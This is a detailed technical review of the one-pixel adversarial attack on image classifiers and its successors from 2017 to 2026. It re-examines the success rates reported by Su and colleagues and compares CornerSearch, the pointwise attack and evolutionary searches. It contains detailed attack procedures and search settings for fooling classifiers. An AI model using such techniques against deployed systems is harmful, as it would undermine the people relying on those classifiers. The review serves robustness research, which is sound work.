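Many people run the one-pixel attack with someone else's code, and its settings can be very different from those in the 2017 paper. Torchattacks, a widely used Python library of attacks, has a function that cites the paper but defaults to 10 candidates and 10 generations. *One Pixel Attack*, a teaching notebook, stays closer to the original.

| Setting | Paper | Torchattacks default | Teaching notebook |
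|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 400 | 10 | 400 |
| Maximum generations | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Maximum children | 40,000 | 100 | 40,000 |
| Starting colours | Normal distribution | Random within the valid range | Normal distribution |
| Crossover | None | None | None |
| Early stop | Target class above 50%, or true class below 5% | Label changes | Label changes |

The default search in Torchattacks produces 1/400 as many children as the paper's full search. It starts with at most ten pixels, about 1% of the positions in a CIFAR-10 picture, and runs for only ten generations. A low success rate may therefore mean that the search was too short, not that the network resists one-pixel changes, and results from the default settings are not replications of the 2017 experiments. A user can set the population to 400 and the generations to 100, but the starting colours and the stopping rule would still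 differ from the paper's.

The stopping rule affects how confidently the network misclassifies the final image, as well as how long the search runs. A search that stops when the label changes can end with dog at 0.45 and cat at 0.44, while under the paper's rule for targeted attacks it would have continued towards 50%. If one-pixel examples that barely cross the boundary transfer poorly, as Liu and colleagues' smallest dense changes did, two implementations of the one-pixel attack with different stopping rules could produce different transfer rates from the same pictures and networks.

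The notebook, *One Pixel Attack*, uses the DE function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, with its default mutation settings. These start each child from the best candidate found so far instead of a random one, and draw $F$ at random between 0.5 and 1 instead of fixing it at 0.5. Starting from the current best usually makes a search converge faster, but with less of the variety that Su and colleagues wanted from DE.

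The notebook's only one-pixel run failed, even with 400 candidates and 100 generations. A VGG16 network gave the correct label for a photograph of a deer a probability of 99.96%. The best change the search returned, a strong red pixel at (28, 22), lowered that to 95.03%, so the label stayed the same. With four pixels, the same code caused a truck to be classified as a plane with 99.65% probability.

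## The reported success rates and what they count, 2017 to 2019

People usually quote a success rate of about 70% for the one-pixel attack. Su and colleagues got that figure by averaging over three networks, which they attacked using a modified set of CIFAR-10 images. On the standard CIFAR-10 test set, their average was about 30%.

### How the headline figure changed

Su and colleagues posted the paper in October 2017 and revised it several times before it appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation* in 2019. The first version reported a success rate of 73.8%, apparently for a single network. Later versions covered three networks and reported the unweighted mean of their success rates as the main figure.

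| Version | All Convolutional Network | Network in Network | VGG16 | Mean | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | – | – | – | 73.8% (one network) | 98.7% |
| November 2017 | 73.80% | 73.04% | 66.08% | 70.97% | 97.47% |
| February 2018 | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% | 68.36% | 73.22% |
| Final text | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% | 67.97% | 74.03% |

Su and colleagues calculated these untargeted success rates from targeted searches. They counted a picture as a success if at least one of its nine searches worked.

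The difference between 68.36% and 67.97% comes entirely from Network in Network. It is too small to matter, but people cite both figures, depending on which version of the paper they read. The survey by Yuan and colleagues gives earlier figures, a 70.97% success rate and 97.47% confidence, which Su and colleagues had replaced by February 2018. The outdated confidence figure is the more misleading of the two because it suggests that the networks were almost certain of their wrong labels.

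### Why the confidence fell

Confidence here is the average probability that the network gives to the wrong class, counting only successful attacks. It depends heavily on when the search stops. In the November 2017 version, the search continued until the probability of the wrong class passed 99%, so the average was close to that. In the February 2018 version, Su and colleagues lowered the threshold to 50%. The average fell to 73.22% because the search stopped sooner, not because the networks had become much harder to fool.

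In the final text, Su and colleagues give the threshold as 90%. But the average confidence for two of the three networks is the same to two decimal places as in the February 2018 version (79.40% and 75.02%), and so is the average number of evaluations for every network. The results therefore probably come from the same searches, and one of the two thresholds must be a mistake. The average confidence doesn't show which one, because under a 50% rule a candidate can jump from 40% to 95% in one generation, and under a 90% rule successes that never reach 90% pull the average down.

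The correct threshold would matter to anyone testing these images for transfer. The average colour change on the three CIFAR-10 networks is also larger in the final text, at 123 to 145 levels compared with 100 to 115 in the earlier one, but the number of evaluations is again the same.

### Two sets of CIFAR-10 pictures

In February 2018, Su and colleagues described their pictures as a random selection from the CIFAR-10 test set. In the final text, they attributed the same rates, 68.71% and 63.53%, to Kaggle's version of that set, which has 300,000 pictures instead of the standard 10,000. According to Kaggle, 290,000 of these are junk images added to discourage cheating, and the other 10,000 are the official test pictures with trivial modifications. Su and colleagues found duplicates, rotations, clipping, blurring and random bad pixels in the Kaggle set. They argued that this made the set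 more realistic, since pictures in practice often contain unknown noise.

They then repeated the attack on the standard test set, and the success rates were much lower.

| Network | Kaggle, any wrong class | Standard, any wrong class | Kaggle, chosen wrong class | Standard, chosen wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 68.71% | 22.60% | 19.82% | 3.41% |
| Network in Network | 71.66% | 35.20% | 23.15% | 4.78% |
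| VGG16 | 63.53% | 31.40% | 16.48% | 5.63% |

The three untargeted rates on the standard set correspond to 113, 176 and 157 pictures out of 500, with 95% intervals of about 19% to 26%, 31% to 39% and 27% to 36%. The difference between Network in Network and VGG16 could therefore be due to chance, but the All Convolutional Network seems harder to fool than either. On the Kaggle pictures, VGG16 had been the hardest to fool.

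The Kaggle rates do not correspond to whole numbers of pictures in the same way. Su and colleagues say they used 500 pictures per network, so every rate should be a multiple of 0.2%. None of the three rates in the final text is, so they must have left some pictures out or used a different number. This probably has little effect on the rates, but readers cannot recover the exact counts from the paper.

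### Why the Kaggle rates are higher

The success rates in the two experiments have different denominators. On the standard set, Su and colleagues attacked only pictures that the network classified correctly. On the Kaggle set, they attacked all the selected pictures, including misclassified ones, and treated the network's prediction as the true label, possibly because Kaggle does not publish labels for its test pictures. Under this rule, if the network labels a photograph of a cat as a dog and changing one pixel makes it answer "cat", the attack counts as a success even though it corrected a mistake.

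Misclassified pictures probably raised the Kaggle rates, since a network is often unsure about pictures it gets wrong, but they can't explain most of the gap. The three networks have reported accuracies of 85.6%, 87.2% and 83.3%. If those also held on the Kaggle pictures, 13% to 17% of the pictures were misclassified. Even if the attack flipped all of these, it would still have needed to flip 56% to 68% of the correctly classified pictures to reach the reported totals. Misclassified pictures could account for the whole gap only if the networks got 47% to 60% of the Kaggle pictures wrong.

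Running nine searches per picture does not explain the gap either, because a single search gives similar rates. Su and colleagues measured untargeted success both ways on the standard set. Nine targeted searches on each of 300 pictures gave rates of 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%, and a single untargeted search on each of 500 pictures gave 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40%.

That leaves the pictures as the most likely cause. Su and colleagues suggested that the networks classify the cleaner standard pictures more accurately and with more confidence, which leaves a larger margin for one pixel to overcome. This is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate the effect of the pictures, because Su and colleagues also retrained all three networks between the two experiments, after removing a pooling layer from Network in Network and a normalisation step from the All Convolutional Network. A better-controlled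 test would attack the same trained networks with both sets of pictures and count only the correctly classified ones.

For most purposes, the standard-set rates are better to quote because other researchers can obtain the same pictures with reliable labels, and the denominator is clear. The final text's abstract gives only the Kaggle rate as a number and describes the original set as having "the same vulnerability".

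### Targeted attacks

A targeted success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, where each attempt pairs a picture with a chosen wrong class. With nine wrong classes per picture, 300 pictures produce 2,700 attempts. On the standard set, the final rates of 3.41%, 4.78% and 5.63% correspond to 92, 129 and 152 successes.

In an earlier version, Su and colleagues reported 96, 133 and 162 successes, or 3.56%, 4.93% and 6.00%. The later version has lower counts and slightly higher average confidence, which would happen if they had removed a few low-confidence successes in a recount. They may have been correcting for cases they call "semi-successful" and do not count, in which the picture's label changed, but not to the chosen class.

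The targeted rates also show how many wrong classes the attack can reach from each picture. On the Kaggle set, multiplying the rates by nine gives averages of 1.8, 2.1 and 1.5 wrong classes per picture for the three networks. These averages include pictures that the attack could not get misclassified. Among vulnerable pictures alone, the averages are between 2.3 and 2.9. On the standard set, the averages for vulnerable pictures are about 1.3 for the first two networks and 1.7 for VGG16, so the attack could reach only one or two wrong classes from most of them.

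Su and colleagues found a picture of a dog that they could get classified as any of the other nine classes by changing one pixel, each time with nearly 100% confidence. They describe such pictures as rare. Their statement that the experiments created 36,000 adversarial images needs care, because five experiments of 500 pictures with nine searches each would make only 22,500 attempts, and most of the one-pixel attempts failed.

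### Which classes turn into which

Some label changes were much easier to cause than others. Changing one pixel often switched the classifier's label from cat to dog, but hardly ever from cat to automobile. Su and colleagues concluded that pictures of the same class tend to be easily mistaken for the same other classes. They found the same confusion between cats and dogs on the standard test set, so the unusual Kaggle pictures did not cause it.

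For most pairs of classes, with some exceptions, the attack worked about equally often in both directions. Against Network in Network, it could easily turn ships into other classes but had difficulty doing the reverse. On the standard set, it often turned ships into airplanes but seldom turned airplanes into ships. Su and colleagues suggested that if a class occupies a long, thin region of the space of possible images, most of its images lie close to a boundary, so changing one pixel can easily move them out, while images from other classes are less likely to land in that region.

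In the first version of their paper, Su and colleagues also tried to explain why some pictures were misclassified after changes to three or five pixels but not after any one-pixel change they tried. They conjectured that the regions around these pictures have many thin, pipe-like extensions parallel to the axes. A one-pixel change would move along the inside of a pipe, while changing several pixels at once could move sideways through its wall. The observation is consistent with this conjecture, but also with the simpler explanation that changing more pixels moves the image further and gives the search more options.

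The exceptions differed between networks. Su and colleagues took this to mean that an attacker would find them hard to exploit, since a class that is weak in one network may not be weak in another. This comparison is about as close as they came to testing transfer.

### Three and five pixels

Changing more pixels raised the success rate, especially for targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants a particular wrong label. On the Kaggle pictures, the targeted rate rose from 19.82% with one pixel to 40.57% with three and 44.00% with five. The untargeted rate rose from 68.71% with one pixel to 86.53% with three and was 86.34% with five.

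The five-pixel attack should never do worse than the three-pixel attack on the same pictures, because any three-pixel solution is also allowed under a five-pixel limit. The small drop could be due to a failure of the search, which had to choose 25 numbers instead of 15 with the same 400 candidates, or to a difference between networks. In the main text, Su and colleagues say they ran both attacks on the All Convolutional Network, but the caption to their results lists Network in Network for the five-pixel attack. If the caption is right, the figures for one, three and five pixels do not all come from the same network. In the first version of the paper, the untargeted rates rose from 73.8% for one pixel to 82.0% for three and 87.3% for five.

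### One network on ImageNet

Su and colleagues also tested the attack with larger photographs from ImageNet on one network, a version of AlexNet with an accuracy of about 57%. In February 2018, they reported that altering one pixel changed the label of 41.22% of 600 pictures from the validation set. In the final version of the paper, the rate is 16.04%, on a much smaller sample from the test set.

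A drop from 41% to 16% is too large to be due to chance, even with small samples, and Su and colleagues do not explain it. One possible cause is a change in how they prepared the images. In the final version, they say they converted each photograph to a lossless format and shrank the whole image rather than cropping the centre, and they warn that this choice can affect both AlexNet's accuracy and the attack's success. The earlier version does not describe the preparation, so it is unclear whether it changed.

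The number of pictures is also uncertain. An intermediate version gives 150 and the final text gives 105. A 16% rate would mean about 24 successes out of 150 (95% interval roughly 11% to 23%) or 17 out of 105 (roughly 10% to 24%). Neither total gives exactly 16.04%, although 17 out of 106 does. The result rests on about 20 successes against a single network that was already five years old in 2017. It shows that changing one pixel out of more than 50,000 can sometimes be enough, but it is a weak basis for estimating how often.

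The denominator is also unclear. AlexNet misclassifies about 43% of ordinary pictures, so the success rate could hardly have been as low as 16% if those mistakes had counted as successes. Su and colleagues must have either left these pictures out or, as on the Kaggle set, treated AlexNet's own prediction as the true label. ImageNet's organisers did not release the labels for the 2012 test set, which makes the second more likely.

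The confidence on ImageNet was low, at 5.53% in February 2018 and 22.91% in the final text. Su and colleagues attributed this to their fitness function, which does not reward raising the probability of any particular wrong class. They also claimed that the attack reduced AlexNet's output to a "nearly uniform" distribution over the 1,000 classes. The final figure does not support this, because a uniform distribution would give each class 0.1%, and 22.91% is over 200 times that. The network's confidence could, for example, have been split mostly among five or six similar objects.

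### Random changes as a control

To check whether differential evolution was doing anything useful, Su and colleagues compared it with random one-pixel changes on the Kaggle pictures.

| Network | Differential evolution | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 68.71% | 49.70% |
| Network in Network | 71.66% | 41.72% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% |

Random changes did surprisingly well against the first two networks, and Su and colleagues concluded that vulnerable pixels are quite common in them. Any estimate of how common depends on how many random changes they tried, but they give contradictory figures. They first say that they made 100 random changes to each picture, then that both methods used 80,000 evaluations.

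Random search succeeded on roughly half of the pictures for the All Convolutional Network. If it made 100 tries per picture, vulnerable pixels would be common, because an even chance of success requires about 0.7% of all possible one-pixel changes to flip the label. In a CIFAR-10 picture, that could mean about seven pixels that work in any colour, or about 70 that work in a tenth of colours. If it made 80,000 tries, vulnerable pixels could be extremely rare, because an even chance requires only one change in 115,000 to work.

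The two readings also lead to different conclusions about differential evolution. If random search had only 100 tries, the comparison was unfair, because the evolutionary search starts with 400 random candidates and could have won just by testing more pixels. If both had 80,000 evaluations, the higher success rates are good evidence that evolution helps, particularly against VGG16, where it succeeded four times as often as random search. But 80,000 is twice the maximum for one search with the settings in the paper, and less than a quarter of the maximum for nine searches, so it is not clear what Su and colleagues were counting.

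Against the All Convolutional Network, the successful random changes had a higher average confidence than the evolved ones, 87.73% compared with 79.40%. This does not mean that random search finds better pixels, because it succeeds mainly on the easiest pictures, while differential evolution also succeeds on harder ones that lower its average. Su and colleagues also recorded the most confident random change for each picture, whereas the evolutionary search stopped early.

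For the All Convolutional Network and Network in Network, the choice of pictures affected the success rate more than the choice of search did. Random changes fooled the All Convolutional Network on 49.70% of Kaggle pictures, while the evolutionary search fooled it on only 22.60% of standard ones. For Network in Network, the rates were 41.72% and 35.20%.

### Compared with local search and the fast gradient method

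Su and colleagues compared their results with published figures for local search and the fast gradient sign method. In February 2018 they used their Kaggle rates, and in the final text they replaced these with the lower rates from the standard test set.

| Attack | Network in Network | VGG | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, February 2018 version | 72.85% | 63.53% | 1 |
| One pixel, final text | 35.20% | 31.40% | 1 |
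| Local search | 97.89% | 97.98% | 33 and 30 on average |
| Fast gradient sign method | 93.67% | 90.93% | 1,024 |

The final version of "One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" keeps the earlier caption, which concludes that one pixel is enough for "most of the natural images". That was true of the Kaggle rates, but the rates now in the table are about a third. The paper also still calls the attack "competitive" with earlier methods that change far more of the picture. On the standard test set, the one-pixel attack succeeds much less often than either of those methods, as one would expect when it changes so little of the image.

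The rows also count different things. The one-pixel rates in the final text cover only correctly classified pictures, while the local search figures are error rates over a whole test set. To compare them, the one-pixel rates must be converted to error rates. If the retrained VGG16 were still 83.3% accurate, flipping 31.40% of its correct answers would raise its error rate from 16.7% to about 43%. The same calculation for Network in Network gives an increase from 12.8% to about 43%. Both results are less than half the error rate under local search.

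## More pixels, smaller changes and other searches, 2018 to 2024

The one-pixel attack fails on most standard CIFAR-10 images. When it succeeds, it often leaves an obvious dot, because its fitness function doesn't penalise large colour changes. Researchers next allowed more pixels, limited the change to each one, or replaced differential evolution with another search. They also began to study why changing a single pixel can change a classifier's prediction.

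### Five pixels with a penalty on colour

In their 2018 follow-up, Su and colleagues kept the 400 candidates and 100 generations but let each candidate change five pixels. They also added the size of the change to the fitness:

$$\text{fitness} = 0.25\,P + 0.75\,\frac{R+G+B}{256}$$

Lower scores are better in this formula, where $P$ is the probability of the original class and $R$, $G$ and $B$ are the average changes to the red, green and blue values of the altered pixels.

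These weights penalise colour changes heavily. Lowering $P$ from 1 to 0 improves the fitness by 0.25, and changing each colour value by about 28 levels worsens it by the same amount. Suppose a candidate changes each value by 40 levels and the network assigns probability 1 to a wrong label. Its fitness is 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 for the untouched picture if the network assigns probability 1 to the right label there. The search would therefore discard an adversarial example it had already found.

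Su and colleagues reported results for two values of the scale factor $F$, which sets how far each child moves from existing candidates. Colour changes are averages per colour value, on the 0–255 scale.

| Network | Success, F = 0.5 | Colour change | Success, F = 0.1 | Colour change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 72.29% | 24.64 | 71.86% | 20.44 |
| Network in Network | 78.24% | 18.99 | 77.64% | 14.76 |
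| VGG16 | 61.28% | 24.62 | 56.49% | 22.98 |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 26.69% | 6.19 | 31.87% | 2.36 |

The paper describes the attack as changing five pixels by an average of 19.39 levels per channel. That figure is the average for the three CIFAR-10 networks with $F = 0.1$, but the abstract combines the colour changes from those runs with the higher success rates from $F = 0.5$, for which the average change was 22.75. Over five pixels and three channels, 19.39 levels adds up to about 291. The one-pixel attack changed its single pixel by a total of 300 to 435 levels, depending on the network and the version of the paper, so the new attack mostly spread a similar amount of change over more pixels.

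The success rates are not much better than those of the one-pixel attack. Su and colleagues say only that they drew 500 pictures per network from the test set. They had described the Kaggle pictures the same way in early 2018, so these may be Kaggle pictures too. If they are, the comparable one-pixel rates are 64% to 72%. Changing five pixels without a colour penalty had reached about 86%. The 500 pictures may also include some that the networks already misclassified, because the attack starts from the predicted label.

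The penalty also slowed the search, which could stop early only when the fitness fell below 0.007. Even if $P$ were zero, that would require the three colour changes to total less than 2.4 levels. Su and colleagues found that the searches used the full 40,000 evaluations on average.

The ImageNet result is hard to interpret. Changing five of 51,529 pixels by two levels should flip the predicted class only when two classes were almost tied, and a third of the pictures are unlikely to have been that close. The average colour change may include failed attacks, where the penalty would have pushed it towards zero.

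### Following one pixel through the network

A convolutional network computes a stack of feature maps in each layer. Each map is a grid of numbers showing how strongly the network responds to one learned pattern at each position. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, ran a network on a picture before and after a one-pixel change and compared the feature maps. For layer $i$, their propagation map is

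$$PM_i = \max_k\left(FM_{i,k} - FM^{adv}_{i,k}\right),$$

where $k$ numbers the feature maps in that layer and the maximum applies separately at each position. A second version takes the average over the maps instead. Either way, the result is one image per layer showing where the change has reached and how strong it is.

Their main example is a successful attack on ResNet using a CIFAR-10 image. The effect started in a small spot and widened until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. Some widening is inevitable, because if each layer combines 3×3 blocks, one changed pixel affects 9 positions in the first layer, 25 in the second and 49 in the third. The propagation maps also show that the effect need not fade as it spreads. In places, the difference was close to the largest value in the original feature map. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable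 Adversarial Attacks*, saw the same pattern in another CIFAR-10 network. Their adversarial images differed from the originals in 0.21% of the input values on average, but in 19.45% of the values in the last hidden layer.

Failed one-pixel changes can spread as far through the network as successful ones. In one of Vargas and Su's failed examples, the effect almost disappeared before the last layer. In another, it stayed strong and the network's confidence fell from 99% to 52%. In a third, it was similarly strong, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. They also averaged the maps over 1,000 attacks, of which 318 succeeded. The maps for successful and failed attacks looked very similar, except that the successful pixels tended to be nearer the centre of the picture.

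Propagation therefore explains how one pixel can influence the whole network, but not why the label changes. The label change presumably depends on whether the disturbance favours another class and how small the margin was beforehand, and the maps don't show either of these.

Vargas and Su also tested how much the pixel's position matters. They ran the one-pixel attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and for each successful attack they applied the same colour change to a different pixel of the original picture.

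| Test | ResNet | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel attack, share of 5,000 pictures | 33% | 59% |
| Same change at an adjacent pixel, share of successes | 31.3% | 33.1% |
| Same change at a random pixel, share of successes | 3.1% | 4.9% |

In a vulnerable picture, a change that works at one pixel also works at roughly 32 to 50 of the 1,024 positions on average, and it is much more likely to work at an adjacent pixel than at a distant one. Vargas and Su concluded that the weak point is a receptive field, the patch of the picture that feeds one unit of the network, rather than an individual pixel. This is plausible because a convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere, so moving the changed pixel by one place mostly moves its effects by one place. But moving it by one place still made the attack fail about two times in three.

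The neighbouring-pixel rates are similar for ResNet and LeNet, an older and much smaller network. Vargas and Su searched for the original pixel separately on each network, so this similarity is not evidence of transfer.

### An attack that needs only labels

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, introduced the pointwise attack, a decision-based search for the fewest changed pixels. It works backwards from a heavily altered picture:

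1. Add salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, until the network gives a wrong label.
2. Go through the changed pixels one at a time, restoring each to its original value. Keep the restoration if the label stays wrong, and undo it otherwise.
3. Repeat step 2 until no pixel can go back without the correct label returning.

Like Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, this one can leave more changes than necessary, depending on the order in which it removes them, so Schott and colleagues ran it ten times. The final image is close to the decision boundary because undoing any one of its remaining changes restores the correct label.

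They tested it on MNIST's 784-pixel digits. The medians in the table include failed attacks, counted as needing infinitely many changes, and digits that a network already misclassified, counted as needing none.

| Network | Median pixels, noise alone | Median pixels, pointwise attack | Accuracy when 12 pixels may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 44 | 9 | 19% |
| Network trained against dense changes | 13.5 | 4 | 0% |
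| Schott and colleagues' model | 182.5 | 22 | 78% |
| Their model, with black-and-white input | 158.5 | 36.5 | 82% |

The second network came from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who had trained it on examples in which every pixel could change by up to 30% of the brightness range. It resisted those changes well, but altering fewer pixels was enough to make it give a wrong label than was the case for the ordinary network. Robustness to dense changes therefore does not guarantee robustness to sparse ones. Croce and Hein later found the same on MNIST with up to 15 pixels changed, where robust accuracy was 0% for this network and 9.2% for an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, with up to 10 pixels changed, training against dense changes raised robust accuracy from 2.2% to 10.8%, while training against sparse changes raised it to 46.0%.

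### Eight colours at every pixel

Croce and Hein's own attack, CornerSearch, is score-based. It tests eight fixed colours at every pixel instead of evolving one: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. These are the corners of the colour cube, where each of the three values is either 0 or 255. If the margin changed linearly with each colour value, one of the corners would always be the most harmful colour. Networks are not linear in this way, so a muted colour might occasionally work where all eight corners fail.

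The first stage is an exhaustive scan, so the computation it needs depends on the size of the picture. The table compares this scan with the 2017 one-pixel search by differential evolution. The ImageNet average for that search comes from slightly larger pictures, 227 pixels on each side.

| Picture | Pixels | Queries for one full scan | Average queries for successful DE search | Maximum for DE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
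| 32×32 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 12,400 to 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 224×224 | 50,176 | 401,408 | 25,600 | 40,000 |

On a CIFAR-10 picture, the scan takes less computation than the average evolutionary search. If the scan fails, no single pixel set to any of the eight colours can change the label, whereas a failed evolutionary search might have missed one that does. On the larger picture, the scan takes ten times the maximum computation for differential evolution, though the evolutionary search covers a much smaller share of the picture.

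If no single pixel is enough, CornerSearch combines them. For each wrong class, it ranks the one-pixel changes by how much they raise that class's score relative to the original class's, and keeps the best 100. It then makes 1,000 random combinations of two changes, then three, and so on up to 50. The change in position $i$ of a list of $N$ has a probability of

$$P(i) = \frac{2N-2i+1}{N^2}$$

of selection at each draw, so with $N = 100$ the best one is 199 times as likely as the last. The attack also builds combinations from a general ranking for any wrong class. On CIFAR-10 that makes up to 10,000 queries for each number of pixels. A picture that needs two pixels therefore costs at most 18,192 queries, but a search that fails after trying 50 costs about 498,000.

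The combinations don't depend on one another, so a computer can evaluate them in large batches, whereas differential evolution has to finish one generation before starting the next. Random combination also avoids committing to the best single pixel, which may not belong to the best pair.

Croce and Hein compared CornerSearch with other attacks on a Network in Network model, using the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set. All the counts are of whole pixels.

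| Attack | Needs gradients | Success rate | Mean pixels | Median pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch | No | 99.56% | 2.75 | 2 |
| Pointwise, ten runs | No | 100% | 4.63 | 3 |
| SparseFool | Yes | 100% | 16.10 | 12 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | Yes | 100% | 16.55 | 11 |
| Saliency map attack | Yes | 100% | 54.5 | 47 |

Changing two pixels was enough for at least half of these pictures. Both gradient-free searches changed far fewer pixels than the gradient-based ones. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) reports a similar average for a different search, 2.62 pixels on CIFAR-10.

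Croce and Hein also claimed that CornerSearch performs better than evolutionary attacks, but they did not compare it with any. The query counts above suggest that CornerSearch is more efficient on small images, although a fair test would require running both attacks on the same network.

On photographs, CornerSearch changed fewer pixels than SparseFool but took much longer. Croce and Hein tested both attacks on 89 correctly classified pictures from a version of ImageNet that groups some of its classes into nine broad ones. CornerSearch succeeded on 93.26% of them, with a median of 50 changed pixels, and took 953 seconds per picture. SparseFool succeeded on all of them, with a median of 101 changed pixels, and took 17 seconds per picture.

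Extreme colours are easy to see, so Croce and Hein made a second version whose changes are harder to see. It brightens or darkens a pixel without replacing its colour, and allows larger changes where neighbouring pixels already vary. A pixel in a flat area, or along a straight horizontal or vertical edge, cannot change. With a budget of 100 pixels, this version left an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 52.4%. The unrestricted attack left 2.2% with a budget of 10, so much of the power of sparse attacks comes from colours that stand out.

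### Evolution with two objectives

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2023), at Delft University of Technology, returned to differential evolution in *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples*, this time for full-size photographs. Each candidate is a list of any number of changed pixels. The search creates a child from its parent by adding pixels, deleting one, or applying the usual differential formula to the colours.

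The single-objective version is designed only to change the label. It reduces the gap between the two highest probabilities until the label changes, then raises the probability of the wrong class. The multi-objective version also minimises the number of changed pixels. These aims conflict because the label is easier to change when more pixels are altered.

The search keeps candidates that no other candidate beats on both aims, whereas the 2018 attack combined probability and colour into one score. For example, a candidate that changes 30 pixels and gives the wrong class a probability of 0.7 can survive alongside one that changes 12 pixels and gives it 0.4. A candidate with 35 pixels and 0.6 ranks lower because it is worse than the first on both aims.

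Bartlett and colleagues attacked 50 ImageNet pictures on each of five networks, ten times per picture. They reported these averages for VGG16:

| Version | Changed pixels | Share of picture | Generations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-objective | 67 | 0.13% | 32 | 176 seconds |
| Multi-objective | 54 | 0.11% | 90 | 547 seconds |

The second objective removed about a fifth of the changed pixels but nearly tripled the number of generations. It also significantly lowered the success rate on 11 of the 50 pictures. With 20 candidates per generation, the attack used an average of about 640 queries without the second objective and 1,800 with it, far fewer than a CornerSearch scan of a picture this size.

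The changes affect a small share of the picture, but 54 pixels is far more than one or five. For the multi-objective version, the count ranged from 6 to 140. The test pictures may have been easier to attack than average, since Bartlett and colleagues chose ones that a similar network, VGG19, classified correctly with 80% to 90% confidence, leaving out those above 90%. ImageNet also has many closely related classes, and changing "grey fox" to "coyote" counted as a success.

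*Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2024) extended the test to 150 pictures and four multi-objective methods. The single-objective search still had the highest success rate. NSGA-II, the selection method used in 2023, changed the fewest pixels, and MOEA/D changed the most.

They then added a clean-up stage similar to the second half of the pointwise attack. It picks a changed pixel at random and moves its colour back towards the original in steps, stopping just before the correct label returns. A pixel that returns fully to its original colour no longer counts as changed. For a photograph of a Welsh springer spaniel, this reduced the NSGA-II result from 16 pixels to 2 and the MOEA/D result from 6,098 to 3. The total colour change in the NSGA-II image fell by 88% according to the figures in the paper's table, although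 the text gives 42.86%. This is one picture, but it suggests that the evolutionary searches left many unnecessary changes, even with an objective for pixel count.

### What the studies measured

The studies used different measures of success and size, so their results are hard to rank directly.

| Study | Success | Size of change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, 2018 | Success rate and confidence | Average colour change, five pixels | Evaluations |
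| Vargas and Su, 2019 | Success rate | Differences in feature maps, one pixel | None |
| Schott and colleagues, 2018 | Accuracy at 12 pixels | Median pixels | None |
| Croce and Hein, 2019 | Success rate and robust accuracy | Mean and median pixels | Running time |
| Bartlett and colleagues, 2023 | Success rate | Median pixels | Generations and running time |
| Bartlett and colleagues, 2024 | Success rate | Pixels and total colour change | Generations and running time |

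None of these papers reported a transfer rate for sparse examples. Schott and colleagues made examples on substitute networks and tried them on other models, but only with dense changes. Bartlett and colleagues attacked the same pictures on five networks and stored the results, so they had almost everything they needed for a transfer test, but they ran a new search on each network instead of testing it on the images that had fooled the others.

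## Newer searches and the current evaluation standard, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, researchers have built faster searches for few-pixel changes and combined several of them into a standard test of how well a network resists such changes. One group also repeated the one-pixel attack on ImageNet with a much larger sample than Su and colleagues used.

### One pixel on ImageNet, tested again

Su and colleagues measured their final ImageNet success rate, 16.04%, on about 105 pictures and one network. In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026) used five searches to attack 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures on three networks. They allowed 40,000 queries per picture on AlexNet, to match the 2017 limit, and 10,000 on InceptionV3 and VGG16.

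Their main interest was consensus-based optimisation (CBO). Like differential evolution (DE), it keeps a population of candidates, each with a position and a colour. In every step, it computes a weighted average of them called the consensus point:

$$c = \frac{\sum_n x_n\, e^{-\alpha f(x_n)}}{\sum_n e^{-\alpha f(x_n)}}$$

Here $x_n$ is the $n$th candidate and $f$ is the quantity the attacker wants to lower, in this case a version of the margin. Each candidate moves towards the consensus point and also gets a random push, which is larger the further the candidate is from that point. The candidates therefore explore widely while they are spread out and move less once they have gathered in a small area.

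The setting $\alpha$ controls how much extra weight the best candidates get in the average. Suppose two promising pixels lie in columns 20 and 200 of a photograph. Their plain average is column 110, where changing a pixel might do nothing. With a large $\alpha$, the consensus point lies close to the better pixel.

Two of the other searches estimate a gradient from samples. Natural evolution strategies (NES) keep one candidate, test slightly altered copies of it and move in the direction that improved the score. Consensus hopping does nearly the same but uses CBO's weighting. The last search, a (1+1) strategy, makes one random change at a time and keeps it if the score improves. It draws its changes from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces a very long jump.

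The query counts in the table are for AlexNet and cover only successful attacks.

| Search | InceptionV3 | VGG16 | AlexNet | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DE, reported by Su and colleagues | – | – | 16.04% | 25,600 | – |
| DE, new run | 7.1% | 11.1% | 15.4% | 3,871 | 785 |
| CBO | 7.5% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 3,475 | 310 |
| Cauchy (1+1) | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.9% | 561 | 18 |
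| Consensus hopping | 2.4% | 3.8% | 1.8% | 2,237 | 1,225 |
| NES | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1,417 | 52 |

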